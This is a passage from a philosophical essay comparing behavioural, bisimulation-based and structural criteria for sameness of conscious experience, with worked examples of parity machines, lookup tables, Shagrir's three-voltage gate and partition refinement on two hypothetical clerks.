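| d | c | b | odd |

No input history distinguishes a from b, or c from d, so the canonical structure has only two states.

| State | Next state on input 0 | Next state on input 1 | Output |
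|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | {a, b} | {c, d} | even |
| {c, d} | {c, d} | {a, b} | odd |

Kanai and Ma call the difference between a and b an implementation-level distinction. They don't mention that this difference carries information. The machine's state also records whether it has received an even number of 0s (a or c) or an odd number (b or d). That record can never affect an output, and the quotient removes it.

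On this view, if S in state x and T in state y have the same complete future behaviour, they also have the same consciousness-relevant properties. Kanai and Ma offer this principle as what a functionalist ought to mean by sameness of organization. They do not claim to have shown that functionalism is true, or which structures are conscious. The principle implies that a memory like the machine's count of 0s makes no difference to experience. In a human, this would have to be a memory that no question, smell or drug could ever cause to affect anything the person did. A defender can reasonably doubt that we have any idea what it would mean for such a memory to affect someone's experience.

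### Equal behaviour gives the same canonical structure

Kanai and Ma's theorem is that if two deterministic systems, S and T, have the same inputs and outputs and the same complete behaviour from their starting states, then Can(S) and Can(T) are isomorphic.

The idea of the proof is to build the canonical structure from the behaviour alone, without looking inside either system. Let B(w) be the output after history w, counted from the start. For each history u, define the residual behaviour

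Bᵤ(v) = B(uv)

which gives the output after any further history v, once u has already happened. These residuals can themselves serve as the states of a machine. It starts in B, it goes from Bᵤ to the residual for "u, then i" when it receives i, and in Bᵤ it displays B(u).

If u leads any system S with behaviour B to the state x, then the complete future behaviour of x is Bᵤ. Two reachable states are therefore equivalent if and only if they have the same residual. Pairing each class in Can(S) with its residual is one-to-one and preserves outputs and transitions, so Can(S) is isomorphic to the machine of residuals. The same is true of Can(T), so Can(S) and Can(T) are isomorphic. The parity example has only two residuals, one for an even number of 1s so far and one for an odd number, however many states the actual machine has.

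Kanai and Ma acknowledge that the mathematics is old. Automata theorists use essentially the same construction, which goes back to Myhill and Nerode, to find the smallest machine with a given behaviour. Their new proposal is that functionalists should state their theories of consciousness as claims about this object.

### Whether this is behaviourism

Kanai and Ma deny that it is. By "behaviour" they mean how a system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs, not just what it happens to do or a finite sample of its responses. They also stress that Can(S) is a system of states and transitions. A belief or a pain has a role in attention, memory, learning and later thought, and they think a structure of possible transitions can capture that role but a list of outward responses cannot.

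This is a good answer to anyone who confuses the view with behaviourism about actual behaviour. It is a weaker answer to the behaviourists who worked with dispositions, because the theorem implies that B determines everything in Can(S). Someone who knew all of a system's dispositions could write down its canonical states without looking inside it. The remaining disagreement is about what a disposition is. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block recalls Gilbert Ryle's view that brittleness is only the fact of breaking easily, not a cause of breaking. A canonical functionalist says instead that the system really is in some state that, together with the next input, causes what happens next. This difference matters if one wants mental states to explain behaviour, but the behaviourist and the functionalist would still agree about which systems are alike.

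Canonical functionalism avoids the objection that beliefs have no dispositions of their own. In the definition, x is the state of the whole system, including its desires, and that state does have dispositions.

Perfect actors are a harder case for this view. Block describes Putnam's "super-super-spartans", who feel pain but have no disposition to show it. If some input would eventually make a Spartan in pain act differently from a comfortable one, their complete behaviours differ, and the canonical functionalist can say that they feel different things. That input could even be a drug or a question asked forty years later. If no input would ever do this, the view implies that they feel the same. Anyone who is sure that pain could be hidden this thoroughly has a counterexample. I doubt that anyone's intuitions about pain are reliable when no conceivable drug could reveal it.

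Canonical functionalism's implications for paralysed people depend on the choice of interface. Block lists paralysed people and brains in vats among the traditional counterexamples to behaviourism, since they can be in pain without any disposition to wince. Suppose the outputs are bodily movements and a man is completely and permanently paralysed. His output is the same after every input history, so all his states are equivalent and his canonical structure has a single state. A brick has the same structure, so the principle implies that the man and the brick have the same experience. Canonical functionalists can avoid this implication by moving the interface inwards, to the nerves that leave the brain. Kanai and Ma already treat the choice of interface as a substantive part of any theory of consciousness, and the comparison with the brick is a reason to reject bodily movements as the outputs.

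### Deterministic systems close the gap between behaviour and bisimulation

We can compare Moore machines using the process equivalences if we treat their inputs as actions and give each state an arrow back to itself labelled with its output, such as "show even". Two machines then have the same complete behaviour exactly when they have the same traces. The resulting transition systems are deterministic, and deterministic systems are trace equivalent exactly when they are bisimilar.

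To prove this, let p and q be states of deterministic systems, and let p R q mean that Traces(p) = Traces(q). Suppose that p R q and p –a→ p′.

1. Since a is a trace of p, it is a trace of q, so q –a→ q′ for exactly one q′.
2. A sequence σ is a trace of p′ if and only if aσ is a trace of p, because a leads from p only to p′. The same holds for q′ and q.
3. Since p and q have the same traces, so do p′ and q′. Hence p′ R q′.

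The same reasoning applies to the steps of q, so R is a bisimulation. Conversely, bisimilar states have the same traces in any system.

Step 2 depends on determinism. In the process a.b + a.c, the sequence ab is a trace, but a can also lead to a state where b is impossible. In a deterministic system, each trace belongs to exactly one path, so the traces fix the whole unfolded tree. Only isomorphism can still distinguish deterministic systems with the same behaviour, such as the four-state and two-state parity machines.

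Over a fixed interface, a behaviourist who counts all dispositions and a functionalist who requires bisimilar organization agree about every pair of deterministic systems, because equal behaviour guarantees bisimilarity in such systems. This is probably the best argument for the coarse view. It answers critics who say that behaviour leaves out how inner states lead to one another, if they measure inner organization by bisimulation.

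The agreement can fail when we describe a deterministic brain coarsely. In the earlier example, a person might answer the question a with b (yes) when rested and c (no) when tired.

```
rested    s –a→ m       m –b→ e
tired     s′ –a→ m′     m′ –c→ e′
```

Each state here has only one possible next step. A coarser description might ignore tiredness before the question and merge s and s′. From the merged state, a can lead to either m or m′, which gives a.b + a.c. A still coarser description might also merge m and m′, which gives a.(b+c). Both coarser descriptions are true of the same person and have the same traces, but they are not bisimilar. Under the first, the person has settled on an answer after hearing the question, while under the second both answers are still open.

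Functionalists usually describe minds at a grain far coarser than the full physical state, so the choice between behaviour and bisimulation still matters for them. Kanai and Ma's theorem covers only deterministic systems, and they accept that applications will need approximate, probabilistic and coarse-grained versions. They compare their construction with the ε-machine of computational mechanics, which groups together histories that give the same probabilities for every future. This grouping would not distinguish having settled on an answer from being undecided. If one person picks an answer at random on hearing the question and another picks at random only when speaking, the same history gives the same probabilities of future behaviour for both. A probabilistic version along these lines would therefore stay near the trace end of the scale.

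### Putnam's claim that functionalism implies behaviourism

Putnam reached a similar-sounding conclusion by a different route in *Representation and Reality* (1988), after he had given up functionalism. He argued that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite automaton. Suppose an automaton without inputs goes through the states A, B, A, B. A rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so we can label its states during the first and third minutes "A" and its states during the second and fourth minutes "B". The rock then goes through the automaton's states in the right order.

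It is harder to show that a rock implements an automaton with inputs and outputs, because we cannot relabel the inputs and outputs at will. But we can still relabel the states in between. On this reasoning, any system with such an automaton's inputs and outputs also has its inner states. Functional organization would then amount to behaviour, and functionalism would imply behaviourism.

Putnam's claim depends on a very liberal notion of implementation, in which any grouping of physical states counts if it fits the run that actually happened. Kanai and Ma call this a "cheap trick" and require the correspondence between physical and computational states to hold across all inputs and perturbations for which the computation is defined. Most functionalists would want some restriction like this, and Putnam's argument fails under it.

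The collapse for deterministic systems still holds under the restriction, because it already concerns all input histories. It is also a weaker result than Putnam's. If states could be relabelled as freely as Putnam allows, a physical copy of the two-state parity machine would also implement the four-state machine, including its count of the 0s. The theorem about deterministic systems implies that the two machines are bisimilar, but not that the smaller one counts the 0s.

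### The argument from testability

Defenders of the coarse view can also appeal to the limits of experimental evidence. Researchers learn about other people's experience mainly from reports and other behaviour. If two systems respond alike to every input, such evidence can never support the claim that their experiences differ.

Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, used this thought against theories that make consciousness depend on how a system's parts interact. Their main targets were integrated information theory and recurrent processing theory, which holds that perception becomes conscious when activity feeds back from higher brain areas to lower ones. On both theories a feedforward network, through which signals travel in one direction only, is never conscious. The argument has four premises:

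- Science relies on physical measurements, which in this field rest on subjective reports.
- For any recurrent system, one with feedback, there are feedforward systems with the same input-output function, and vice versa.
- No experiment can distinguish two systems with the same input-output function unless it measures their internal workings.
- Researchers cannot assume in advance that some kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, because they are trying to find out how the two are connected.

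If proponents of these theories accept that the feedforward copy is conscious, their theories are false. If they deny it, no experiment could support the denial, and Doerig and colleagues conclude that the theories are then outside science.

In one thought experiment, a surgeon replaces the brain's recurrent sound-processing areas with a feedforward implant that turns the same incoming spikes into the same outgoing ones. The patient still says she enjoys the sound of drizzle, and her results on every hearing test are unchanged. Conversely, an engineer can raise a network's Φ, integrated information theory's measure of consciousness, as far as she likes by inserting a suitable device and then a second network that undoes the device's effect on the output. With similar methods, she could build a system that reports seeing a cat but, according to the theory, experiences the smell of ham.

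The second premise needs a qualification, because a feedforward network with a fixed number of layers can take account of only a limited stretch of past inputs, whereas the parity machine keeps count for as long as inputs keep coming. The copy therefore matches the machine's behaviour only for a limited time. This hardly matters for Doerig and colleagues, since every experiment ends, but it does matter for a view about complete behaviour. The fourth premise is more open to dispute. Researchers can calibrate brain measurements against people's reports and then use them where reports are missing, as they do with unresponsive patients. The two sides disagree about whether researchers may extend those measurements to an unfolded brain that gives all the usual reports.

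Doerig and colleagues exempt functionalist theories because these identify consciousness with what a system does. Global workspace theory, for example, says that information becomes conscious when it is available to many processes across the brain, and Doerig and colleagues sketch a feedforward network that does this. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) points out a drawback of treating a workspace as purely functional: even a giant lookup table might implement one, and nobody has a principled method for telling which input-output functions imply a workspace.

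In *Falsification and consciousness*, Kleiner and Hoel (2020) argue that the difficulty extends far beyond theories of causal structure. They divide experimental data into two parts. An experimenter infers the subject's experience from one part, usually the reports, and a theory predicts it from the other, usually brain measurements. A substitution replaces one system with another that gives the same reports but for which the theory predicts an incompatible experience. The experimenter infers the same experience for both systems, so at least one prediction conflicts with that inference. Kleiner and Hoel prove that if the internal data can vary freely while the reports stay fixed, such a substitution exists for every possible report. In that case, either every inference from reports is wrong or the theory is already false.

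Kleiner and Hoel's second theorem is a problem for behaviourists, although the first may seem to favour them. If the reports completely determine the data that a theory uses for its predictions, then either the theory is already falsified or no experiment can falsify it. For example, no report could contradict a theory that people experience some part of whatever they can report. A researcher could tell that this theory would survive an experiment just by knowing which reports the experiment allows. Kleiner and Hoel name behaviourism and early input-output functionalism as theories of this kind.

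Ganesh (2021), in *No Substitute for Functionalism*, replies that a change in the internal data need not change the prediction. Ganesh takes the distinction between two levels of description from *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies*. A Level-1 description includes only how functional states lead to one another and to outputs. A Level-2 description also includes how the system encodes those states, for example in which bits. Ganesh illustrates this with two circuits for a tollbooth that counts in cycles of eight, one with feedback and one without. The state 100 in one circuit has the same place in the cycle as 111 in the other, so a Level-1 theory predicts the same experience for both, while a theory sensitive to encoding may not.

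Ganesh then proves that no substitutions exist for Level-1 theories, because a change that preserves all input-output pairs also preserves the functional structure and hence the prediction. Ganesh also argues that these theories are not unfalsifiable by definition, because several functional states can share an output, so a report does not reveal which state the system is in.

These two defences are hard to combine. The proof needs data about every input-output pair, since only complete behaviour guarantees the same functional structure. But by Kanai and Ma's theorem, such complete data determine the canonical structure and therefore the theory's predictions, which is the situation in Kleiner and Hoel's second result. A real experiment gives only finite data, which allow a Level-1 theory to be tested but make substitutions possible again. For example, one machine might report parity correctly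 for three inputs and then jam, while another reports it correctly and never jams. The two give the same reports in a three-input experiment but are in different functional states throughout.

The testability argument is therefore stronger as an objection to the coarse view's rivals than as support for the view itself. Even if no experiment could show that two behaviourally identical systems differ in experience, it wouldn't follow that their experiences are the same.

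### Block's lookup table

Block's best-known objection to behaviourism uses a machine that holds an hour's conversation by looking up each reply. People could type only finitely many different conversations in an hour. In the thought experiment, a very large team lists all those in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge's next sentence, it searches for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. In a variant, the programmers store a tree with a single reply at each point, which makes the machine deterministic.

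Block thinks this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the intelligence belongs to the programmers, although its replies would be sensible whatever the judge typed. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and relays each one's moves to the other. He concludes that two systems can be alike in all their actual and potential behaviour and still differ in intelligence because of how they process information, a view he calls psychologism. He extends the example from typing to behaviour in general by arguing that an intelligent creature could have senses that register only finitely many different stimuli in a given time.

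The parity machine is small enough to write out as a lookup table. For three binary inputs, the table needs 15 states (1 + 2 + 4 + 8), one for each input history of up to three digits.

```
no input        ε even
one input       0 even      1 odd
two inputs      00 even     01 odd      10 odd      11 even
three inputs    000 even    001 odd     010 odd     011 even
                100 odd     101 even    110 even    111 odd
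```

Each input digit moves the machine from its current history to the one with that digit added at the end, so the input 1 takes it from 01 to 011. The machine then displays what the programmer wrote in the entry for that history, without ever adding anything up.

For three inputs, this table has the same input-output behaviour as the two-state machine and is also bisimilar to it. If we pair every history marked "even" with {a, b} and every history marked "odd" with {c, d}, then up to the third input each step on one side leads to a pair that still matches. The trees match too, because unfolding the two-state machine for three inputs produces exactly these fifteen histories. A functionalist who wants to exclude the table therefore can't do so by moving from traces to bisimulation, or even to tree equivalence. Of the relations on van Glabbeek's scale, only isomorphism distinguishes the two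 within those three inputs, because the table has 15 states and the machine has 2. But isomorphism also distinguishes the four-state parity machine from the two-state one, and few people think the four-state machine isn't a genuine parity machine.

The table has no entries after the third input, and Block's machine has none after an hour, so neither reproduces the complete behaviour of the system it imitates. But this does little to protect the view, because a table that covered every possible lifetime of stimuli would match a mortal person until death. If we extend the parity table to all finite histories, it has infinitely many states, which Kanai and Ma's quotient reduces to the same two as before.

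Kanai and Ma reply to the objection by distinguishing two kinds of table. A simple table that pairs each current input with an output has no memory and will usually fail. It could not even report parity, since the input 1 should produce "odd" the first time and "even" the second. A table large enough to contain every residual behaviour, with the right transitions between them, realizes the canonical structure. Kanai and Ma say that if the canonical structure wholly determines consciousness, a functionalist cannot dismiss this table merely because it is a table, and that anyone who dismisses it must name the further property it lacks. They do not say that the table would be conscious.

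It is fair to ask critics of this view what else is needed, and they have some idea. Block says that his lookup-table machine lacks the "richness" of information processing that intelligence requires, and he suggests that this may involve applying general principles of learning and problem solving. He admits that he cannot say much more. He also stresses that his view isn't chauvinist, since it excludes only certain kinds of processing and allows that Martians with a very different psychology could be intelligent. But his argument is about intelligence, so someone who agrees that the table understands nothing would still need a separate reason to deny that it feels anything.

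*Behaviorism and psychologism* rejects Block's diagnosis and claims that the table's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, reveals its lack of intelligence. If so, the table is not a counterexample to the coarse view. This claim is difficult to defend when the table copies a particular person. Block allows the programmers to use a psychological or physiological theory of Aunt Bertha to work out exactly what she would say, so any fault in the table's replies would also be a fault in hers.

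A defender of the coarse view might do better to point to the table's size. For n binary inputs it needs 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 entries, which is over two million for twenty inputs. At about 265 inputs, fewer than a human eye takes in in an instant, the number of entries exceeds 10⁸⁰, a common estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe. If the invariance principle is a law of nature, as Chalmers intends his own to be, a table too large to exist cannot be a counterexample to it. A functionalist who holds that experience consists in behaviour cannot use this defence, because that claim would have to hold for physically impossible machines too.

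The other solution is to change the interface. The table and the parity machine match only when we look at just their inputs and outputs. An engineer who could reach inside and change a single entry would soon notice the difference. Kanai and Ma did this a month later, adding internal interventions and readings to the comparison.

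## The view that bisimulation is the right standard

Complete behaviour and bisimilarity coincide for deterministic systems, so preferring bisimulation as a standard makes a difference only for nondeterministic ones. Bisimulation is attractive there because, unlike trace equivalence, it distinguishes someone who is still undecided after hearing a question from someone who has settled on an answer.

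Scheutz came to bisimulation by asking instead when a physical system implements a computation. Functionalists need an answer too, because they think a system has a mind if it realizes the right organization.

### Why Scheutz rejected one-to-one matching

A laptop implements a chess program when it runs one. A common account of implementation groups the laptop's physical states into types, pairs each type with one state of the program, and requires the transitions between types to correspond to those between program states. Scheutz claims in *Computational versus Causal Complexity* that accounts based on this kind of isomorphism are untenable and that bisimulation should replace it.

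He had criticized accounts of this kind before. *Do Walls Compute After All?* (Scheutz 1998) discusses John Searle's claim that every object is a digital computer under some description. Jack Copeland had offered a definition of implementation to avoid this conclusion, and Scheutz argued that the definition leads to a similar one. *When Physical Systems Realize Functions* (Scheutz 1999) argues that state-to-state correspondence, together with standard notions of computation, cannot overcome the difficulties Putnam raised with his claim about rocks.

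The weak point is the grouping of physical states. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) replied to Putnam that a real implementation must reliably mirror every transition the automaton could make, including those that never happen. Shagrir explains in *Computation, implementation, cognition* that Scheutz thought this was not enough, because if we may group physical states however we like, simple deterministic systems can still appear to implement "complex, infinite, and non-deterministic computations". Shagrir also cites Christopher Moore, who showed that the motion of one particle bouncing between mirrors can embed a universal Turing machine, which can carry out any computation. The machine's tape and instructions are encoded in the binary digits of the particle's position.

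The person who answers yes when rested and no when tired shows how bisimulation helps, though the example is not Scheutz's. If we merge his rested state s and his tired state s′, the resulting diagram matches a.b + a.c one to one, so a deterministic system seems to implement a nondeterministic process. Bisimulation rules this out because any state related to the start of a.b + a.c must itself allow him to hear the question and then give either answer, and neither s nor s′ allows both answers.

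This strictness is awkward for anyone who hoped that bisimulation would capture indecision. If the full state of a person's brain always fixes the next answer, no state of that brain is bisimilar to one in which both answers are open. By this standard the person is never undecided, even if a psychologist's coarser description includes an undecided state. A defender could reply that the brain's own state leaves both answers open, because events outside the interface, such as a cough from the audience, may still tip the answer. But indecision would then depend on what the interface leaves out.

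Bisimulation alone also doesn't exclude Putnam's rock. If every transition has the same label, say "tick", we can relate the rock's successive physical states alternately to the automaton's states A and B, and this relation is a bisimulation.

Scheutz therefore needs further restrictions, and Shagrir describes two. The first makes implementation always relative to a fixed physical theory, such as circuit theory, which already groups physical states into types. A rock might then implement something complicated relative to quantum mechanics but only very simple automata relative to a theory of medium-sized objects. The second uses what Scheutz calls the characteristic automaton of a system, which "truly captures and reflects the entire causal structure" of the system for the given grouping. The system implements an automaton M only if M is at most as complex as the characteristic automaton.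 Roughly, this means that any system that implements the characteristic automaton also implements M. Unlike bisimilarity, this condition is not symmetric, which is sensible because a calculator that also tells the time can still implement addition.

### The gap between causal and computational complexity

Scheutz also wanted a definition that matches how people who work with computers use the word "implement". Most engineers would accept that the four-state parity machine computes parity, even though it also keeps track of the 0s. Under a bisimulation account it does compute parity, because it is bisimilar to the two-state machine.

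The drawback of this standard is that implementation no longer distinguishes bisimilar systems that are isomorphic from bisimilar systems that are not. Scheutz concludes that one system can be causally more complex than another without being computationally more complex. For example, inputs cause changes in the four-state parity machine that have no counterpart in the two-state machine, but the four-state machine is no more complex as a computer of parity.

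Scheutz thinks that this result leaves computationalism unaffected but that its consequences for functionalism are unclear and need further work. A computationalist can say that the count of 0s is not part of the computation and therefore not part of the mind. But a functionalist defines mental states by their causal relations, and the count of 0s has causes and effects inside the machine, so she has to decide whether it belongs to the machine's organization. If it does, bisimulation is too loose for her. If it doesn't, she needs a reason to disregard some causal relations but not others. The natural reason is that the disregarded ones never affect what the system does, but giving that reason would bring her close to the behaviourist.

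The same gap is a problem for Chalmers's argument that implementing the right computation is enough for having a mind. He holds that experience depends on a system's causal organization, so he needs implementation to guarantee that organization. If implementation guarantees only bisimilarity, two systems can implement the same computation and still differ in their causal organization. Chalmers's best reply is that the computations he has in mind specify a system's components as well as its states, so implementing them requires more than bisimilarity between whole states.

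On a bisimulation account, what a system computes still depends on what causes what in it, but some causal differences do not change the computation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins* (2025) lists Scheutz with Putnam and Chalmers among those who treat computational explanation as a kind of causal explanation.

### Shagrir's circuit that computes two things

Shagrir calls Scheutz's account an important improvement on Chalmers's but doubts that it helps functionalists. A computer scientist can choose how to group physical states by asking what a device is for and which design is easiest to build or use. A functionalist who wants to explain minds can't choose a grouping for the brain by appealing to the fact that brains have minds and rocks don't, because that would make the explanation circular.

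Shagrir's other objection would still apply even if physics fixed the grouping. Its example is a gate with two inputs and three voltage ranges: low (under 2.5 volts), middle (2.5 to 5) and high (over 5). The gate emits a high voltage if both inputs are high, a low voltage if both are low, and a middle voltage otherwise.

| Inputs | Output | Only high counts as 1 | Middle and high count as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
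| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| middle, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| middle, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

If only high counts as 1, the gate is an AND gate, whose output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. If middle also counts as 1, it is an OR gate, whose output is 1 when at least one input is 1. A large circuit built from such gates could implement two equally complicated automata at once. The circuit's characteristic automaton, with three values per gate, is more complex than either, so Scheutz's condition allows both.

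A variant of the gate emits a low voltage if either input is low, a high voltage if both are high, and a middle voltage otherwise. This is an AND gate on both readings. But if both inputs are at 3 volts, the gate computes AND of 0 and 0 on one reading and AND of 1 and 1 on the other. A circuit of such gates could implement the same automaton twice at the same moment, with each implementation in a different state. Shagrir argues that if experience depends on computational state, the circuit could have two minds, one experiencing a wholly red ball and the other a wholly blue one, and neither need be aware of the other.

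Chalmers accepts that one piece of matter can be associated with more than one mind. Shagrir takes the result as a reason to doubt that computation suffices for a mind at all. He considers tying minds to characteristic automata alone, but thinks this is ad hoc, since a woman would then lack a mind if some of her neurons turned out to have three stable levels instead of two.

Replacing bisimulation with a stricter relation would not help. The gate's behaviour matches a logical gate exactly on each reading, so a functionalist who demanded isomorphism between the grouped states would still be left with the same two minds. The objection is about the choice of interface, which every equivalence on the scale requires.

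### Partition refinement on two clerks

Once someone has fixed the interface, a computer can use partition refinement to decide whether two finite systems are bisimilar. This method starts by treating all states as alike and separates them only when it finds a difference.

Two hypothetical clerks repeatedly hear a question (a) and answer yes (b) or no (c). The steady clerk can always give either answer. The other clerk, after saying yes, may fall into a habit of answering only yes.

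```
steady clerk     x0 –a→ x1     x1 –b→ x0     x1 –c→ x0

habitual clerk   z0 –a→ z1     z1 –b→ z0     z1 –c→ z0
                 z0 –a→ z2     z2 –b→ z3     z2 –c→ z0
                 z3 –a→ z4     z4 –b→ z5
                 z5 –a→ z4
```

The clerks have the same traces, because the habitual clerk can always go through z1 and keep both answers open.

The method starts with all eight states in one block. In each round, it lists the actions each state can perform and the blocks each action can lead to. It then puts states from the same block into separate blocks if their lists differ.

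| Round | Blocks afterwards | Reason for the split |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {x0, z0, z3, z5} {x1, z1, z2} {z4} | The states have different menus. |
| 2 | {x0, z0} {z3, z5} {x1, z1, z2} {z4} | From z3 and z5, a leads to z4, where "no" is impossible. |
| 3 | {x0, z0} {z3, z5} {x1, z1} {z2} {z4} | From z2, b leads to z3. |
| 4 | {x0} {z0} {z3, z5} {x1, z1} {z2} {z4} | From z0, a can lead to z2. |
| 5 | {x0} {z0} {z3, z5} {x1} {z1} {z2} {z4} | From x1, b leads to x0; from z1, it leads to z0. |

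A sixth round changes nothing, so the method stops. The starting states x0 and z0 are in different blocks, so the clerks are not bisimilar.

The method never separates bisimilar states. They begin in the same block, and as long as all bisimilar states are together, any step from one has a matching step from the other into the same block. When no more blocks split, any two states in the same block can match each other's steps and end up in the same block again, so being in the same block is a bisimulation. The process must end, because eight states can form at most eight blocks.

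The number of rounds corresponds to how many steps ahead a difference lies. The starting states separate in round 4, and they differ on the formula ⟨a⟩⟨b⟩⟨a⟩¬⟨c⟩⊤, which has four nested actions. The formula is true of a clerk who can hear a question, say yes, hear another question and then be unable to say no.

Only z3 and z5 remain together. Merging them gives the smallest system bisimilar to the habitual clerk, with five states instead of six. For a Moore machine with its outputs as labels, this procedure merges the same states as Kanai and Ma's canonical structure. A functionalist who thinks branching matters can therefore use it to extend their construction to nondeterministic systems.

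Bisimulation separates x1 from z1, but the bisimulation principle still allows them to have the same experience, because it makes bisimilarity sufficient for the same experience, not necessary. Both clerks have heard the question and could say yes or no, and they differ only because one of them could later acquire a habit. It would be strange if that possibility affected what the clerk is experiencing now. A functionalist who thinks that only the near future matters could stop after a few rounds and propose a looser principle, though any particular number of rounds would be hard to justify.

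### What a tester needs to detect each difference

Van Glabbeek imagines an observer who tests processes by pushing buttons, an idea he takes from Milner. This observer can motivate most of the equivalences in his spectrum. Two processes are equivalent under a given way of testing if they allow the same observations. The definition of each equivalence determines what the tester needs.

| Equivalence | What the tester needs |
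|---|---|
| Traces | a record of the actions in a run |
| Completed traces | a record, and a sign that the process has stopped for good |
| Failures | a record, and a way to block chosen actions and see whether the process gets stuck |
| Simulation | a record, and copies of the process made in mid-run |
| Ready simulation | a record, copies, and a view of what each copy refuses |
| Bisimulation | all of these, and a guarantee of seeing every possible outcome |

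A tester who can copy a process can find out what else it could have done at the same point. Suppose she is testing a.b + a.c + a.(b+c), which has the same failures as a.b + a.c. After the action a, she makes two copies and tries b on one and c on the other. If both attempts succeed, the process was in the state b+c, which a.b + a.c can never reach.

Even a tester who can copy the process and see refusals cannot distinguish a.(b.c + b.d) from a.(b.c + b.d) + a.b.c, the pair that ready simulation could not separate. In the larger process, a can lead to a state where d is never possible after b. If the tester tries b on ten copies of the process in that state, none of them can then perform d. But ten copies of the smaller process could all take the branch that leads only to c, so the same observation is possible with both.

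To rule this out, she needs to know that she has seen every outcome. If the branch is chosen by chance, with a probability of one half for each, twenty copies are almost enough, because the probability that they all miss the branch to d is (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million. But if some condition outside the description determines the branch, exact copies will all take the same one, however many she makes. She would have to vary that condition too, possibly without knowing what it is.

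A programmer can save a running program's complete state and restart it many times with different random numbers, whereas no neurologist can copy a brain in the middle of a thought. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins* argues more generally that our access to artificial systems is often limited only by what our tools can feasibly compute. Some differences that would be untestable in people can therefore be tested in software.

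### Whether bisimulation is behaviourism with a better tester

A critic may say this equipment shows that bisimulation is behaviourism with an idealized experimenter. The tester presses buttons, watches what happens and makes copies of the process, but never looks inside it. By Hennessy and Milner's theorem, two processes with finitely many states are bisimilar exactly when no such tests could distinguish them. Each part of Hennessy-Milner logic corresponds to something the tester does. She tests ⟨a⟩φ by trying a and then testing φ, φ ∧ ψ by using two copies, and ¬φ by relying on the guarantee that she would have seen φ succeed if it could.

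The terminology of process theorists fits this reading. Van Glabbeek describes a process as the behaviour of a system, and bisimilarity as one criterion for when two systems behave alike. Hennessy and Milner called their version observational equivalence.

*A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* uses similar terminology. According to predictive processing, the brain uses a model of its environment to predict its sensory input. The paper represents both the model and the environment as systems whose hidden states change and produce observations with certain probabilities. Some proponents say that the model must copy the environment's structure. Others object that the environment is too complex for any brain to copy, and that a model can succeed without doing so. To make this objection precise, the paper compares bisimulation with two related notions from coalgebra to find which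 comes closest to what proponents of predictive processing claim. Model and environment can match in the observations they produce over time even if their hidden states do not correspond one to one.

The paper defines behaviour as a system's outputs over time and sets aside the psychologists' debate about behaviour and inner processes. It compares an agent's model with its environment rather than comparing two minds, so it offers no direct support for a bisimulation principle about experience. But it does show that a relation between hidden states can serve as an account of sameness of behaviour.

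Behaviourists have always relied on the facts that copying a system reveals, though copying may look like something they shouldn't need. Henry, for example, may be disposed to reply in English if addressed in English, and in French if addressed in French. He has both dispositions now, without anyone having to duplicate him. A behaviourist who counts all the dispositions a system has at each moment, including dispositions to acquire further ones, already accepts everything that bisimulation compares. She would disagree with a defender of trace equivalence, who pools all the runs of a system and so can't tell which dispositions it has at the same time.

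The opposite reading is that the tests only reveal facts about internal states, as a thermometer reveals a temperature. On this reading, a process passes the test for indecision because it was undecided. Bisimulation is defined by states and steps, with no reference to a tester. Copying a process mid-run also presupposes internal states, since the copy is useful only if it is in the same state as the original.

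This reading has some formal support. Two processes with infinite branching can satisfy the same formulas of Hennessy and Milner's original logic without being bisimilar, so bisimilarity draws distinctions that no finite test can detect. The support is limited, because a critic can allow the tester infinitely many copies of a process, and because such cases don't arise when minds are described as having finitely many states.

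If the critic's tester has all the equipment she needs, the same systems are bisimilar on both readings, so the two are equivalent as invariance principles. They differ over what explains a match in experience. On the behaviourist reading, two systems have the same experience because they have the same dispositions. On the other reading, they have the same experience because their internal states correspond, and their shared dispositions are evidence of that correspondence.

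The behaviourist reading seems closer to the truth, because bisimilarity guarantees so little about a system's internal structure. Every process, deterministic or not, is bisimilar to its own unfolding, in which each state is a path through the original. Suppose Aunt Bertha sometimes settles on an answer at random before she speaks. A table of her possible conversations that leaves every answer open until it is typed would have the same traces without being bisimilar to her. But Block's programmers could fix this by adding a separate entry for each answer she might have settled on. The table would then be bisimilar to her over the hour, but it would still be a lookup table. A functionalist who thinks the table has the wrong internal structure will need either a wider interface or a standard that depends on how a system's states are built from parts.

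## The view that internal structure must also match

Bisimulation over inputs and outputs can't exclude a large enough lookup table, so a functionalist who thinks the table is wrongly built needs a stricter criterion. In the 1990s, Chalmers added a requirement about a system's parts, and in June 2026 Kanai and Ma widened the interface.

An example from Chalmers shows why someone might require internal structure to match as well. One machine outputs zero whatever number it receives. Another works out whether the number is prime, then outputs zero either way. Because both always output zero, they have the same canonical structure, which consists of a single state. Yet a woman who spent an hour on the arithmetic before saying "zero" would surely have a different experience during that hour from someone who said it without thinking. Unlike the machine, she could be asked what she had been doing,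 but it would be odd if her arithmetic felt like something only because somebody could have asked about it.

### Combinatorial-state automata

Chalmers began to consider the parts of states when he examined Putnam's argument about rocks. He asked how much of the argument survives if the transitions must hold for every possible input. Much of it survives if an automaton's states have no parts. Suppose a system records every input it receives and has a dial that stays wherever someone sets it. The record differs after each input history, so we can pair each history with the state the automaton would have reached by then. (The dial supplies spare states to pair with any automaton states that no history reaches.) Every transition then holds. The machine that always outputs zero therefore implements the prime-tester once we attach a dial and a notepad that records its inputs.

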